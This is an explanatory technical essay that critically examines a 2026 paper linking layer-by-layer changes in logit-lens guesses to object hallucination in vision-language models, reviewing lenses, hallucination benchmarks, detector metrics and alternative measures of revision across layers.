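# Overthinking across transformer layers: changing object guesses and hallucination in vision-language models

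## How a vision-language model picks a word, and how its guesses are read at each layer

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image, encoded as vectors, along with text and answers in text. These models describe photographs fluently but sometimes name objects that are not in them, an error called object hallucination. The model computes each word through a stack of processing steps called decoder layers, and a simple technique converts its internal state after any layer into a tentative word. Some researchers now ask whether a model is more likely to hallucinate an object when these tentative words keep changing from layer to layer.

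*Overthinking Causes Hallucination* (Shoby, Huy and colleagues, 2026) opens with two examples. In the first, the caption so far is "On the pavement, there is a". The model's tentative next word is "grass" at layer 3 and "cat" at layers 15, 22 and 30, and it correctly writes "cat". In the second, the caption so far is "At the sink, the person is washing". The tentative word is "apple" at layer 12, "sink" at layer 17, "lemon" at layer 19 and "soap" at layer 27. The model then writes "dish", although the image shows no dish. The paper gives each case an Overthinking Score, which combines the number of different guesses with the average uncertainty across the layers. The score is 0.388 for the cat and 2.701 for the dish. The project page attributes the wrong word to "sink" and "soap", related concepts that led the model to predict something people wash at a sink.

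Two chosen cases cannot establish a pattern. In the second, the word "sink" is already in the prompt, so its appearance at layer 17 may come from the text and have little to do with uncertainty about the picture. Judging this requires some idea of what a tentative word at layer 17 is.

### From image and text to the next token

A language model splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model maps each token to a vector. In a common design for vision-language models, a separate image encoder cuts the picture into patches and produces vectors for them, and an adapter converts these to the same size as the text vectors. The converted vectors, called image tokens, join the text tokens in one sequence, which the decoder layers process.

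The model only predicts the next token. In each run, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one and appends it to the sequence, then runs again. A caption of a hundred tokens takes a hundred runs. The whole "dish" example happens within a single run.

During a run the model holds one vector for each position in the sequence, the hidden state, and every layer modifies it. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, image tokens included, and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron then processes each position separately. The layer adds its result to the vector it received:

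h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state at layer l and f is what that layer computes. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the last hidden state equals the starting vector plus every layer's contribution. An early layer's contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) likens the hidden state to a communication channel that each layer reads from and writes to.

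After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (LayerNorm) and multiplies it by the output projection matrix W to get one score per vocabulary token. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

### Reading a guess before the last layer

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step early. For any layer l it computes

p(l) = softmax(W · LayerNorm(h(l)))

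and so produces a full probability distribution over the vocabulary from an unfinished hidden state. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give a useful way to see what this amounts to. The true output depends on h(l) plus everything the remaining layers will add. The logit lens sets that remainder to zero. In plain words, it gives the token that would come out if every later layer contributed nothing.

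The top-1 token at a layer is the most probable token in p(l), so "cat" at layer 15 means that "cat" has the highest probability there. Shoby and colleagues treat top-1 tokens as the model's hypotheses about the object, but the lens covers the entire vocabulary, so what the literature calls an object hypothesis may not name an object. Their own traces include "throwing", "wooden" and "several".

The entropy of the same distribution, the sum of −p log p over all tokens, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero if one token has all the probability. With natural logarithms, it is about 2.3 if the probability is spread evenly over ten tokens and about 10.4 if it is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000. Entropy and the top-1 token can change independently. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 31% and 30%, a tiny change in the hidden state can swap their order,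 which changes the top-1 token but barely changes the entropy.

### Where the readings go wrong

Training fits the output projection, W, to the last layer only, so earlier layers may store information in a form that W cannot decode. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the logit lens as highly informative for the final third of a network and often gibberish in early layers, where the hidden state may hold, for example, positional information. LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models in the 2026 paper, has 32 layers, so its final third begins at about layer 22. By that rule of thumb, "apple", "sink" and "lemon" would all come from layers where the lens is less reliable. But all three are plausible words for a scene at a sink, and the same lens returned a correct "cat" at layer 15.

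Belrose and colleagues document the failures on text-only models. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-1 token was often the input token at that position rather than a plausible continuation. (The "sink" in the caption is a different case, because it appears several words earlier and attention would have to carry it forward.) The lens is also biased, giving some vocabulary items systematically more probability than the final layer does when averaged over many texts. This bias was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, whereas the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

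If the readings drift in a predictable direction, a sequence of readings does not show the model revising a belief in response to new evidence, and some of the movement from word to word comes from the method used to take the readings.

Even a sensible reading of a hidden state may differ from what the model later uses. Lincroft and colleagues give an example where the hidden state at the word "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, decodes to "France" at layer 20, with "Paris" ranked third. When they copied that state into a run on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which normally ends in "Rome", the model produced "Paris". A method that counts top-1 tokens would record "France" and then "Paris" as two different guesses, even though the state that decoded to "France" already carried enough information to produce "Paris".

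Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to fix the problems they had found. It applies a correction to the hidden state before the output projection. The correction is learned separately for each layer and has the form A(l)·h(l) + b(l), where A(l) is a matrix and b(l) a constant vector. Training adjusts A(l) and b(l) to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final distribution, without changing the model. They report that this resolves the problems, with much lower bias and more accurate predictions at every depth. They also found that the features that most influence the tuned lens tend to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output.

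The tuned lens only partly helps show whether a model revises its guesses between layers. It was tested on text-only models with up to 20 billion parameters. It is also trained to match the model's final distribution, so its readings should settle on the final word sooner and contain fewer different words than the logit lens's. The number of guesses counted would then depend on the lens used. Shoby and colleagues used the plain logit lens.

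### Counting hallucinated objects

The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines object hallucination as generating captions with objects that are absent from the input image or inaccurate. Measuring it requires a list of what each image contains, and most studies take this list from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs annotated by people.

The oldest common yardstick is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It compares the objects that a caption names with the annotated objects and with reference captions written by people. The authors needed both, since either source alone made the hallucination rate too high. CHAIR has two versions:

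- The object version, CHAIRi, divides the number of hallucinated objects by the number of all objects mentioned.
- The sentence version, CHAIRs, divides the number of captions with at least one hallucinated object by the number of all captions.

Suppose one caption names four objects, all in the image, and another names six, one of which is not. CHAIRi is then 1/10 and CHAIRs is 1/2. CHAIRs tends to be worse for long captions, because one absent object is enough to count against a caption and long ones have more chances to include it. Current evaluations tend to use long captions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, asks for a detailed description and allows 512 tokens. CHAIR can also label individual words. In *MetaToken*, Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024) used it to mark every object in a caption as true or hallucinated, which provides labels for training a detector.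 Shoby and colleagues had GPT-4o assign these labels, so any mistakes GPT-4o makes enter both their training and their test data.

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) uses yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", instead of captions. Li and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* after finding that CHAIR was sensitive to the wording of the instruction and biased towards short captions. Half of the questions are about objects in the image, and the rest are about absent objects. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes three ways of choosing the absent objects. The random subset draws them evenly, the popular subset uses frequent object categories, and the adversarial subset uses objects that often appear alongside those in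 the image. The adversarial questions are the most likely to catch a model that relies on learned associations instead of the image. A typical run, as in *Nullu* (2024), uses 3,000 questions per subset, six for each of 500 images.

POPE results do not apply directly to cases like "dish". The answer token in POPE is "yes" or "no", so when the guess changes between layers, it switches between these two words, whereas in a caption it can change to any word in the vocabulary.

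Both benchmarks measure how often a model hallucinates. A detector, which inspects a model and predicts whether a given object is hallucinated, needs other measures. Two basic ones are precision, the share of flagged objects that really are hallucinated, and recall, the share of hallucinated objects that the detector flags. The literature mostly reports these summaries:

- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%.
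- Average precision (AP) averages the precision over all levels of recall. A detector that gives every object the same score gets an AP equal to the share of hallucinated objects, so on rare errors a low AP may still beat chance by a wide margin.
- F1 is 2PR/(P+R), where P is precision and R is recall at one chosen threshold.
- Macro-averaged F1 computes F1 once for the hallucinated objects and once for the real ones, and takes the mean.

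The last two differ greatly when hallucinations are rare. Shoby and colleagues don't specify which kind of F1 they report, but one row of their results suggests it is macro-averaged. On AMBER, a separate set of test images, a rival detector called HalLoc scores an AUC of 50.00, an AP of 2.27 and an F1 of 49.44. A detector that had learned nothing useful would get these scores on data where about 2.3% of the objects are hallucinated. If it called every object real, its F1 would be 0 for hallucinated objects and about 98.9 for real ones, which averages to about 49.4. Flagging every object as hallucinated would give an F1 of only about 4 for the hallucinated class. It seems safe to conclude that the paper's F1 is macro-averaged, which means a detector can score near 50 without catching any hallucinations.

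### Two meanings of "overthinking"

The word "overthinking" has two easily confused uses in this area. One applies to some recent models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers say that such a model overthinks when this reasoning, which spans many tokens of readable text, runs on for too long. Overthinking of this kind also carries a risk of hallucination. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that attention to the image weakens as the chain lengthens. In the paper's own tests on one such model, steps of loose association contained hallucinations about five times as often as ordinary steps.

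The other use of "overthinking", the one meant here, refers to changes from layer to layer while a model computes a single token. It goes back to *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. Kaya and colleagues studied image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. They attached six small internal classifiers to each network, spaced from about 15% to 90% of the way through the computation, to compare the early answers with the final one. By their definition, a network overthinks an image if an internal classifier already has the right answer. The overthinking is wasteful if the final answer is also right, since the remaining layers did nothing useful, and destructive if the final answer is wrong.

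The destructive cases were surprisingly common. VGG-16, a standard network, misclassified 41% of the images in the Tiny ImageNet test set. For 16% of the test set, the final answer was wrong even though at least one internal classifier had been right. Across all the networks and datasets tested, such cases made up as much as half of all errors. In one example, the first internal classifier recognised a banana from its general shape, but the final layer classified it as ice cream based on the exposed top.

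These figures likely overstate how often a network had the right answer and then lost it. Seven imperfect classifiers will make mistakes on different images, so counting an image as solved if any one of them is right raises the total even where later layers do no harm. The internal classifiers also differ from a logit lens because they were trained on the correct labels. A right answer at an early exit shows that a trained classifier can extract the class at that point.

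Kaya and colleagues also built the first detector of this kind. Their confusion score adds up how far the final prediction lies from each internal one. For VGG-16, the normalised score averaged −0.29 on correct predictions and 0.71 on wrong ones, and it separated the two better than the network's own confidence did.

The term "overthinking" then spread to language models through work on early exit, which stops the computation at an early layer to save time. *BERT Loses Patience* (2020) cites Kaya and colleagues, and *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022) credits them with the "overthinking problem". *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) used the term for language models that drift towards false examples in their prompt, and DAMO, a decoding method for vision-language models, used it for late shifts towards wrong answers.

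Shoby and colleagues cite none of these works and use "overthinking" more loosely. Kaya and colleagues' destructive overthinking requires the network to produce a right answer and later replace it with a wrong one. Shoby and colleagues don't present any of the four intermediate words shown in their "dish" example as the right answer. Their score rises with every additional word, whether the guesses change from right to wrong, wrong to right, or one wrong word to another.

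## Ways to measure revision across layers

Shoby and colleagues define the Overthinking Score as

S = (U / L) × (H(1) + H(2) + ... + H(L)) / L

L is the number of decoder layers, U is the number of distinct top-1 tokens across them, and H(l) is the entropy of the logit-lens distribution at layer l. The ratio U/L is 1/L if every layer has the same top-1 token and 1 if every layer has a different one. The other factor is the average of H(l) over the layers.

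The score counts distinct words because, the authors argue, the more objects a model goes through, the more likely it is to hit on a confounder, a plausible related concept such as "soap" that pulls the output towards an absent object. It includes entropy because they found that higher entropy went with more hallucination in most layers of LLaVA-1.5. Since the score multiplies the two, it is high only when both are fairly high. It is low when many different words appear across layers but each layer's reading is confident, or when a single word stays on top of a very flat distribution. To justify combining the two quantities, the authors plot them for LLaVA-1.5 and show that hallucinations concentrate where both are high. A sum would also peak there, though, and the paper does not compare a sum with the product.

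We can use the formula to check the paper's opening example, the caption about washing a "dish", which scored 2.701. If the example comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, then U times the average entropy must be 2.701 × 32, or about 86. The average entropy cannot exceed 10.4, so U is at least 9. If the average entropy were 5, U would be about 17. The figure shows only five words, including "dish", so it omits at least four of the words counted in the score, and probably many more. The missing words could be household objects or meaningless readings from the early layers.

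### Variety and switching

Take a model with eight layers and an average entropy of 2, and let letters stand for the top-1 tokens:

- A B B B B B B B contains two distinct tokens, so S = 2/8 × 2 = 0.5.
- A B A B A B A B also contains two, so S is again 0.5.
- A B C D E F F F contains six, so S = 6/8 × 2 = 1.5.

Counting switches from one layer to the next gives 1, 7 and 5. The alternating trace changes at every step, yet it has the same score as a trace that changes once.

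Shoby and colleagues define the score as the number of unique top-1 tokens, but also write that it quantifies "how frequently the model revises its beliefs across layers". The formula measures the variety of top tokens, not how often the top token changes. The entropy term doesn't measure these changes either, because it describes how spread out each layer's distribution is without comparing layers.

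Shuffling the layers would not change U or the average entropy. So A A A A A A A B also scores 0.5, although here the model keeps one word for seven layers and replaces it in the last. If A is the right object, this is the late reversal that Kaya and colleagues called destructive overthinking, but it gets the same score as a guess that settled at layer 2.

Variety may still be the right thing to measure for the paper's hypothesis. If the risk comes from guessing a confounder, each new word is another chance to guess one, and it hardly matters whether earlier words return. In that case, though, "revision" is a misleading name for what the score measures.

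Variety and switching differ most for yes-or-no questions. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether a certain object was in an image and used the tuned lens to read the scores for "yes" and "no" at each layer. They trained simple predictors on these readings to recover properties of the image, such as how much noise they had added to it. Similar readings would allow a direct count of switches, which is how often the higher-scoring word changes from one layer to the next. A count of distinct tokens would reveal much less, because with two possible answers U can only be 1 or 2.

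### Agreement with the final word

Another option is to ask how many of the earlier layers already agree with the last one. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, define internal consistency as

IC = (1 / (L − 1)) × Σ 1[x(l) = x(L)], summed over l = 1 to L − 1

Here x(l) is the top-1 token at layer l, and the bracket is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. High values mean little revision, which is the reverse of the Overthinking Score. The three traces above get 6/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The late reversal, A A A A A A A B, gets 0.

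Internal consistency ignores which words the disagreeing layers predict, so A A A A A F F F gets 2/7, the same as A B C D E F F F, which has six different words. It also doesn't count switches, so A A A A B B B B, which changes once, gets 3/7, the same as a trace that alternates between A and B at every layer.

Xie and colleagues designed the measure for text-only models answering true-or-false questions, but they found a problem that matters for captions too. On one set of logic puzzles, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% regardless of the question. Without a correction, that layer would disagree with every final answer of "False" for reasons unrelated to the puzzle, and it could add two switches to a trace that would otherwise have none.

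Their remedy works on each layer separately. For every question, they divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". They then take the median over the whole dataset and count a reading as "True" only if its value is at least the median. This forces a roughly even split at every layer, which is reasonable because they balanced the datasets to contain equal numbers of true and false answers. The correction does not carry over directly to captions, which have no fixed pair of answers and no known split between them, and the Overthinking Score has no equivalent correction.

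Another version gives the layers different weights, learned from 500 examples per dataset. This avoids choosing in advance which layers to count, but it requires labelled examples.

### Settling depth

A measure based on top-1 tokens treats a swap between two nearly tied words like a complete change of direction. Settling depth avoids this by comparing whole distributions. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distribution at each layer and the final one:

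D(l) = H((p(L) + p(l)) / 2) − H(p(L)) / 2 − H(p(l)) / 2

This is the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average of the two entropies. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, which is 1 with base-2 logarithms, if they share no tokens. The paper doesn't state the base, but one of the thresholds tested was 0.75, which is above the maximum of 0.69 for natural logarithms.

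The settling depth is the first layer at which the smallest divergence so far is at or below a threshold g, which they set at 0.5:

c = min { l : min over j ≤ l of D(j) ≤ g }

The inner minimum can only fall or stay level as l grows, so once any layer has come close enough to the final distribution, the token counts as settled, whatever the later layers do. Suppose the divergences over six layers are 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0. The smallest value so far runs 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0, so the settling depth is 2, even though the distribution is far from the final one again at layers 3 and 4. The settling depth therefore doesn't show whether a guess departed and returned after it first settled.

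Chen and colleagues say they use the running minimum to enforce a strict notion of settling. But the running minimum first drops to 0.5 at the same layer as D, so using it makes the test no stricter. A stricter version would choose the layer after the last one where D is above the threshold, which is layer 5 in this example.

The table compares the measures on the letter traces. Since letters don't specify whole distributions, the divergence is assumed to be below the threshold whenever the top-1 token matches the final one and above it otherwise.

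| Trace | Overthinking Score | Switches | Internal consistency | Settling depth | Stricter settling depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B B B B B B B | 0.5 | 1 | 6/7 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A B A B A B | 0.5 | 7 | 3/7 | 2 | 8 |
| A B C D E F F F | 1.5 | 5 | 2/7 | 6 | 6 |
| A A A A A A A B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Which trace shows the most revision depends on the measure. Internal consistency and settling depth are better suited to studying late reversals, while a study of competing objects needs a count of distinct words. Neither settling depth nor internal consistency can distinguish a useful late change from a harmful one unless the correct word is known. Chen and colleagues treat late settling as a sign of productive effort in text-only models, which is almost the opposite of how Shoby and colleagues interpret a long run of guesses.

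### Which layers count

The Overthinking Score includes every layer, even the early ones where the logit lens is least reliable. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that in text-only models, tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominate the early top-1 readings under this lens, which makes those readings hard to trust. The most likely reason it gives is that this group contains tens of thousands of tokens. Nearly random readings will usually fall in this group and rarely repeat a token. Noise in the early layers can therefore look like variety, and each noisy layer may add one to U.

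Noise also raises the entropy, so it increases both factors in the product. If each of the first 16 layers of a 32-layer model gives a new word at an entropy of 8, and the last 16 all give "cat" at an entropy of 1, then U is 17, the average entropy is 4.5 and the score is 17/32 × 4.5, or about 2.39. That is not far below the score for the hallucinated "dish", although the guess never changes in the second half of the network. Over the last 16 layers alone, the score would be 1/16 × 1, or about 0.06.

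Real early layers can't always be this noisy. The correct "cat" in the paper's opening example scored 0.388, so with 32 layers, U times the average entropy was only about 12, compared with 76 in the invented case. If the noise is the same for real and hallucinated objects, it makes their scores harder to tell apart but cannot create a difference between them.

The lens can also make U too low. Belrose and colleagues often saw it keep returning the input token in BLOOM and OPT 125M. When this happens, a fault in the lens makes the model appear to revise its guesses little.

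### Which tokens count

Shoby and colleagues get their readings by having a model caption an image, cutting the caption just before an object word, and running the model again on the truncated text. They argue that this confines the predictions to object words. That is true of the final layer, because the model has already written an object word at that point, but earlier layers can still predict other kinds of words.

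Some changes between layers may concern which word comes next rather than which object is in the image. The traces that Shoby and colleagues print in the supplement include "several", "additional", "scattered", "fresh" and "top". In one trace, under the heading "Confounders", the caption breaks off after "A bunch of" and the readings run "fresh", "green", "bananas". All three words fit in the phrase "a bunch of fresh green bananas", so the early readings may not disagree about the object. In another caption, "there are two" leads to "teen", "pairs", "sets" and finally "people". "Pairs" and "sets" fit the grammar after "two" but don't identify any object.

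Synonyms cause a similar problem. For a picture of a train station, the main paper shows "individual", "teen", "passenger" and "people", four distinct tokens that all amount to the guess that the image contains people. In the trace "room", "wooden", "seat", "chair", the last two words mean nearly the same thing, and "wooden" could describe either.

Models also break words into pieces. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to the parts of an image showing a suitcase and read tokens such as "suit" and "lug", apparently the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". If "suit", "lug" and "suitcase" appeared at successive layers, U would count three hypotheses about one object. Plurals and capital letters can have the same effect. Fedzechkina and colleagues allowed for this in part of their analysis by collecting all variants of "yes" and "no".

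The problem also affects the paper's evidence for confounder propagation, the claimed influence of a related concept on the final word. That evidence comes from comparing each intermediate word with the final one in meaning, skipping only exact matches. A reading of "cup" before a final "cups" would therefore look like a closely related concept that influenced the outcome, even though both words name the same object.

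### Comparing one model with another

The maximum entropy is ln V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. It rises from 10.4 for 32,000 tokens to about 12.5 for 256,000, and the highest possible Overthinking Score rises with it. Dividing the entropy by ln V would scale it from 0 to 1 for every model, but models would still differ in how well the lens works on them and in how their vocabularies split words.

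The number of layers also matters. If two models go through the same six words, U/L is 6/32 in a model with 32 layers and 6/64 in one with 64, but the deeper model doesn't obviously revise half as much. Within a single model, these constants don't affect AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and dividing them all by the same number keeps that order. But a cutoff chosen for one model may be far too high or too low for another.

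Settling depth has the same problem. Chen and colleagues call a token "deep-thinking" if it settles at or beyond 85% of the way through the layers (layer 28 or later in a 32-layer model). They measured the share of such tokens in GPT-OSS-120B, a text-only model that can be instructed to use low, medium or high reasoning effort. At higher settings, the same model with the same weights was more accurate but had a lower share of deep-thinking tokens. They suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens, each needing less revision, and warn that the share may not be comparable across models or modes.

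The choice of distance measure also affects the results. On competition mathematics problems from AIME 2025, the correlation between the share of deep-thinking tokens and accuracy was 0.869 with the Jensen-Shannon divergence but −0.698 with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another standard way to compare distributions. The paper attributes such inconsistency partly to the flat distributions of early layers, to which the Kullback-Leibler version is very sensitive. This reversal is a good reason to test any claim about revision with more than one measure.

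### Counting objects in the later layers

A measure closer to the idea of revising a guess about an object would restrict both the tokens and the layers. It could start from a list of objects, such as the 80 categories of MSCOCO, and assign to each object all the tokens that stand for it, including plurals, synonyms and recognisable fragments. At each layer from some starting layer m onwards, it would add up the probabilities of each object's tokens and take the object with the highest total as the guess g(l). The rate of revision would then be

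R = (1 / (L − m)) × Σ 1[g(l + 1) ≠ g(l)], summed over l = m to L − 1

R is 0 if the object never changes after layer m and 1 if it changes at every step. With 32 layers and m = 22, there are ten opportunities to switch. If the train-station words all came from these layers and all belonged to the category "person", they would add no switches. A separate count of distinct objects would preserve the information about variety that the Overthinking Score uses.

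Such a measure should count a layer only when the object words together reach some minimum probability. Otherwise, if a layer gives almost all its probability to "several", the leading object may rest on a tiny remainder. Word fragments can also be ambiguous, since "suit" may also be an item of clothing. Starting at layer 22 would miss any real revision in the middle of the network, so it would make sense to report results for several starting layers. Repeating the measurement with the tuned lens could help check whether the switches depend on how the layers are read.

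No published measure seems to do all of this. Wang and colleagues come closest in their choice of tokens and layers. They keep only the generated tokens that attend strongly to the image, mostly object words, and use layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They also use WordNet, a database of word meanings, to match synonyms such as "car" and "vehicle". But they use the hidden states of image tokens to check whether the image regions support the word the model wrote. They don't track the next-word guess from layer to layer or count revisions.

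Other methods limit which answers or which layers they examine. Fedzechkina and colleagues' yes-or-no readings concern a single named object, so they can't show one object replacing another. For text-only models, *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks the four options of a multiple-choice question at every layer and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. A short list of candidate objects would allow the same approach for images. The reasoning score in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), also for text-only models, is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between selected later layers and the final one. It leaves out the unreliable early layers, but a single large change can produce the same average as repeated switching between two answers.

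## Layer traces of hallucinated and real objects

Counting the distinct words in a trace cannot show whether any of them affected the word the model finally wrote. Shoby and colleagues argue that some did, because the intermediate words tend to resemble the final word in meaning. Each layer builds on the output of the one before, so if "sink" and "soap" appear in earlier layers and the model then writes "dish", the earlier words may have led it to that word. The researchers call this confounder propagation.

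### How the comparison works

The similarity scores come from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that turns a piece of text into a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each object word in a caption, Shoby and colleagues proceed as follows:

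1. Read the top-1 token at every layer with the logit lens.
2. Discard every token that is identical to the final one.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each remaining token and the final one.
4. Keep the highest value, or 0 if no value is above 0.

They call the result semantic alignment. Because it is a maximum, a single word determines it. Suppose "apple", "sink", "lemon" and "soap" had similarities to "dish" of 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The alignment would be 0.5, from "sink", and would still be 0.5 if the other three words had nothing to do with dishes.

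The paper applies this to captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B wrote for MSCOCO photographs. A hallucinated object counts as confounder propagation if its word has a strong semantic correlation with the candidate words from intermediate layers. By this criterion, propagation occurs in 63.69% of hallucinations for LLaVA-1.5, 82.73% for Gemma-3 and 85.46% for Qwen3-VL.

Shoby and colleagues also found, from LLaVA-1.5 alone, that the propagation rate rises with the number of distinct tokens in the intermediate layers and that entropy is linked to hallucination in most layers. They include entropy in the Overthinking Score because of this link. They argue that a confounder can leave the model confident in its mistake by the last layer, and point out that the final-layer entropies of real and hallucinated objects overlap substantially in all three models.

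The entropy result is weaker than "most layers" suggests. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and probably similar entropies. Positive correlations at twenty layers would therefore be far from twenty independent confirmations. The correlations also don't establish the paper's claim that uncertainty accumulates, because an object that is hard to identify could produce flat distributions at every layer without any build-up across them.

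The direction of the causal claim also varies. The paper's hypothesis is that many guesses make a confounder more likely, but on their project page, Shoby and colleagues write that confounders "trigger overthinking", which reverses the direction. The paper's conclusion has a similar phrase. A correlation between the number of guesses and the propagation rate is consistent with either direction.

### Three traces

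The supplement prints ten traces from LLaVA-1.5, each with the caption up to the hallucinated word. One caption describes a keyboard on a desk with a mouse beside it, and breaks off after "In addition to the keyboard and mouse, there is a". The readings across the layers are "keyboard", "mouse" and finally "remote". Both supposed confounders appear a few words earlier in the same sentence, so the lens may be picking up words that attention carried forward from the text. A keyboard and a mouse plausibly make some other handheld device more likely, but they could do this through the caption even if neither was ever the top-1 token at an intermediate layer.

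In another caption, a woman is watching a dog play, and the text breaks off after "The living room is furnished with a". The readings are "table", "chair", "television" and "couch". They resemble each other because each is an ordinary way to finish the sentence. We would expect this resemblance even if "chair" had no effect on "couch", and we would expect much the same trace if the living room did contain a couch.

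In the third example, from the main paper, LLaVA attends strongly to a book that looks like a laptop, and the readings are "keyboard", "laptop" and "laptop". The top word changes little across the layers shown, since "laptop" is already on top before the last of them. The error seems to start with the book's misleading shape. "Keyboard" may have pushed the model towards "laptop", but the book could also have suggested both words independently.

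In five of the supplement's ten traces, at least one intermediate word already appears in the caption (counting "car" where the caption has "cars"). Five of the captions break off in a sentence that begins with "In addition" or "Additionally". Such a sentence calls for another object after the caption has named the main ones, which leaves many options open and encourages the model to guess.

The paper seems to print a layer trace for only one real object, the "cat" in its opening example. Readers therefore cannot check from the printed traces whether "table" and "chair" come before "couch" as often when the image contains a couch as when it does not.

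### Real objects have similar traces

If related words in the middle layers distinguished hallucinated objects from real ones, the average semantic alignment reported in the paper should be clearly higher for hallucinated objects.

| Model | Hallucinated objects | Real objects | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.6% | 41.6% | 41.5% |
| Gemma-3 | 47.9% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 58.6% | 55.1% | 55.5% |

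In LLaVA-1.5, real objects score one point higher than hallucinated ones. In the other two models, hallucinated objects score higher, as expected, by 5.5 points in Gemma-3 and 3.5 in Qwen3-VL. The paper doesn't report the spread of the scores or any confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether these gaps exceed chance. Both correlations and all ten traces in the supplement come from LLaVA-1.5, the only model in which real objects score higher.

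Shoby and colleagues take the high alignment as a sign that intermediate words influence the final one. That may be true, but then intermediate words influence correct answers about as much, and the researchers still need to explain why the influence is harmful only in some cases. The paper also gives no alignment score for unrelated words, so it is hard to tell what counts as high.

The supplement also plots similarity layer by layer and reports that it becomes high from the middle layers onwards for both real and hallucinated objects. The description of this second measurement doesn't mention discarding exact matches. If they were kept, the curves must rise towards the end simply because guesses in later layers match the final word more often.

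A more basic problem is that the propagation rates cover only hallucinated objects, and the paper gives no equivalent rate for real ones. The definition requires a hallucinated final word, so a real couch after "table" and "chair" can never count, however similar the words are. The paper also doesn't give a number for "strong", although it does set a cut-off of 0.6 for the similarity between an object and a scene label such as "kitchen". Applying the same cut-off for "strong" to real objects in LLaVA-1.5 would probably also give a rate close to 64%, since their average alignment is slightly higher, unless the two sets of scores are distributed very differently.

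This matters because real objects are far more numerous. The three averages for Gemma-3 imply that about 15% of its objects were hallucinated, since 43.2 lies about 15% of the way from 42.4 to 47.9. Out of 1,000 objects, about 145 would be hallucinated, 120 of them with propagation. If 70% of the 855 real objects met the same criterion, that would add about 600 cases, so a strongly related word in the middle layers would come before a real object five times out of six. The 70% is a guess, but without the actual figure, we can't tell from the 82.73% rate among hallucinations whether related words are a warning sign.

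### More words give a higher maximum

The link between distinct tokens and propagation is partly a matter of arithmetic. A maximum over many values tends to be larger than a maximum over few. If each intermediate word has a probability q of passing the similarity threshold by chance, and the words are independent, the probability that at least one of n words passes is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 5%, the "propagation rate" is 23% for 5 words, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. It nearly triples between 5 and 20 words although none of the words influences anything. We should therefore expect a rising curve like the one for LLaVA-1.5 with or without confounders.

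The same effect applies to the average alignment. Suppose the similarities of unrelated words follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 5 values is then about 0.32 on average, and the highest of 20 is about 0.39. This difference of 7 points is larger than any gap between hallucinated and real objects in the table. This mean and standard deviation are invented, and the true values may be quite different, but the true values are easy to measure by comparing random pairs of words.

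Traces that settle early add to the bias. The procedure discards exact matches, so an object whose word ranks first at every layer gets an alignment of 0. If real objects settle sooner, as the paper claims, this alone will lower their average. Both effects should raise the scores of hallucinated objects relative to real ones, but in LLaVA-1.5 the hallucinated objects score lower.

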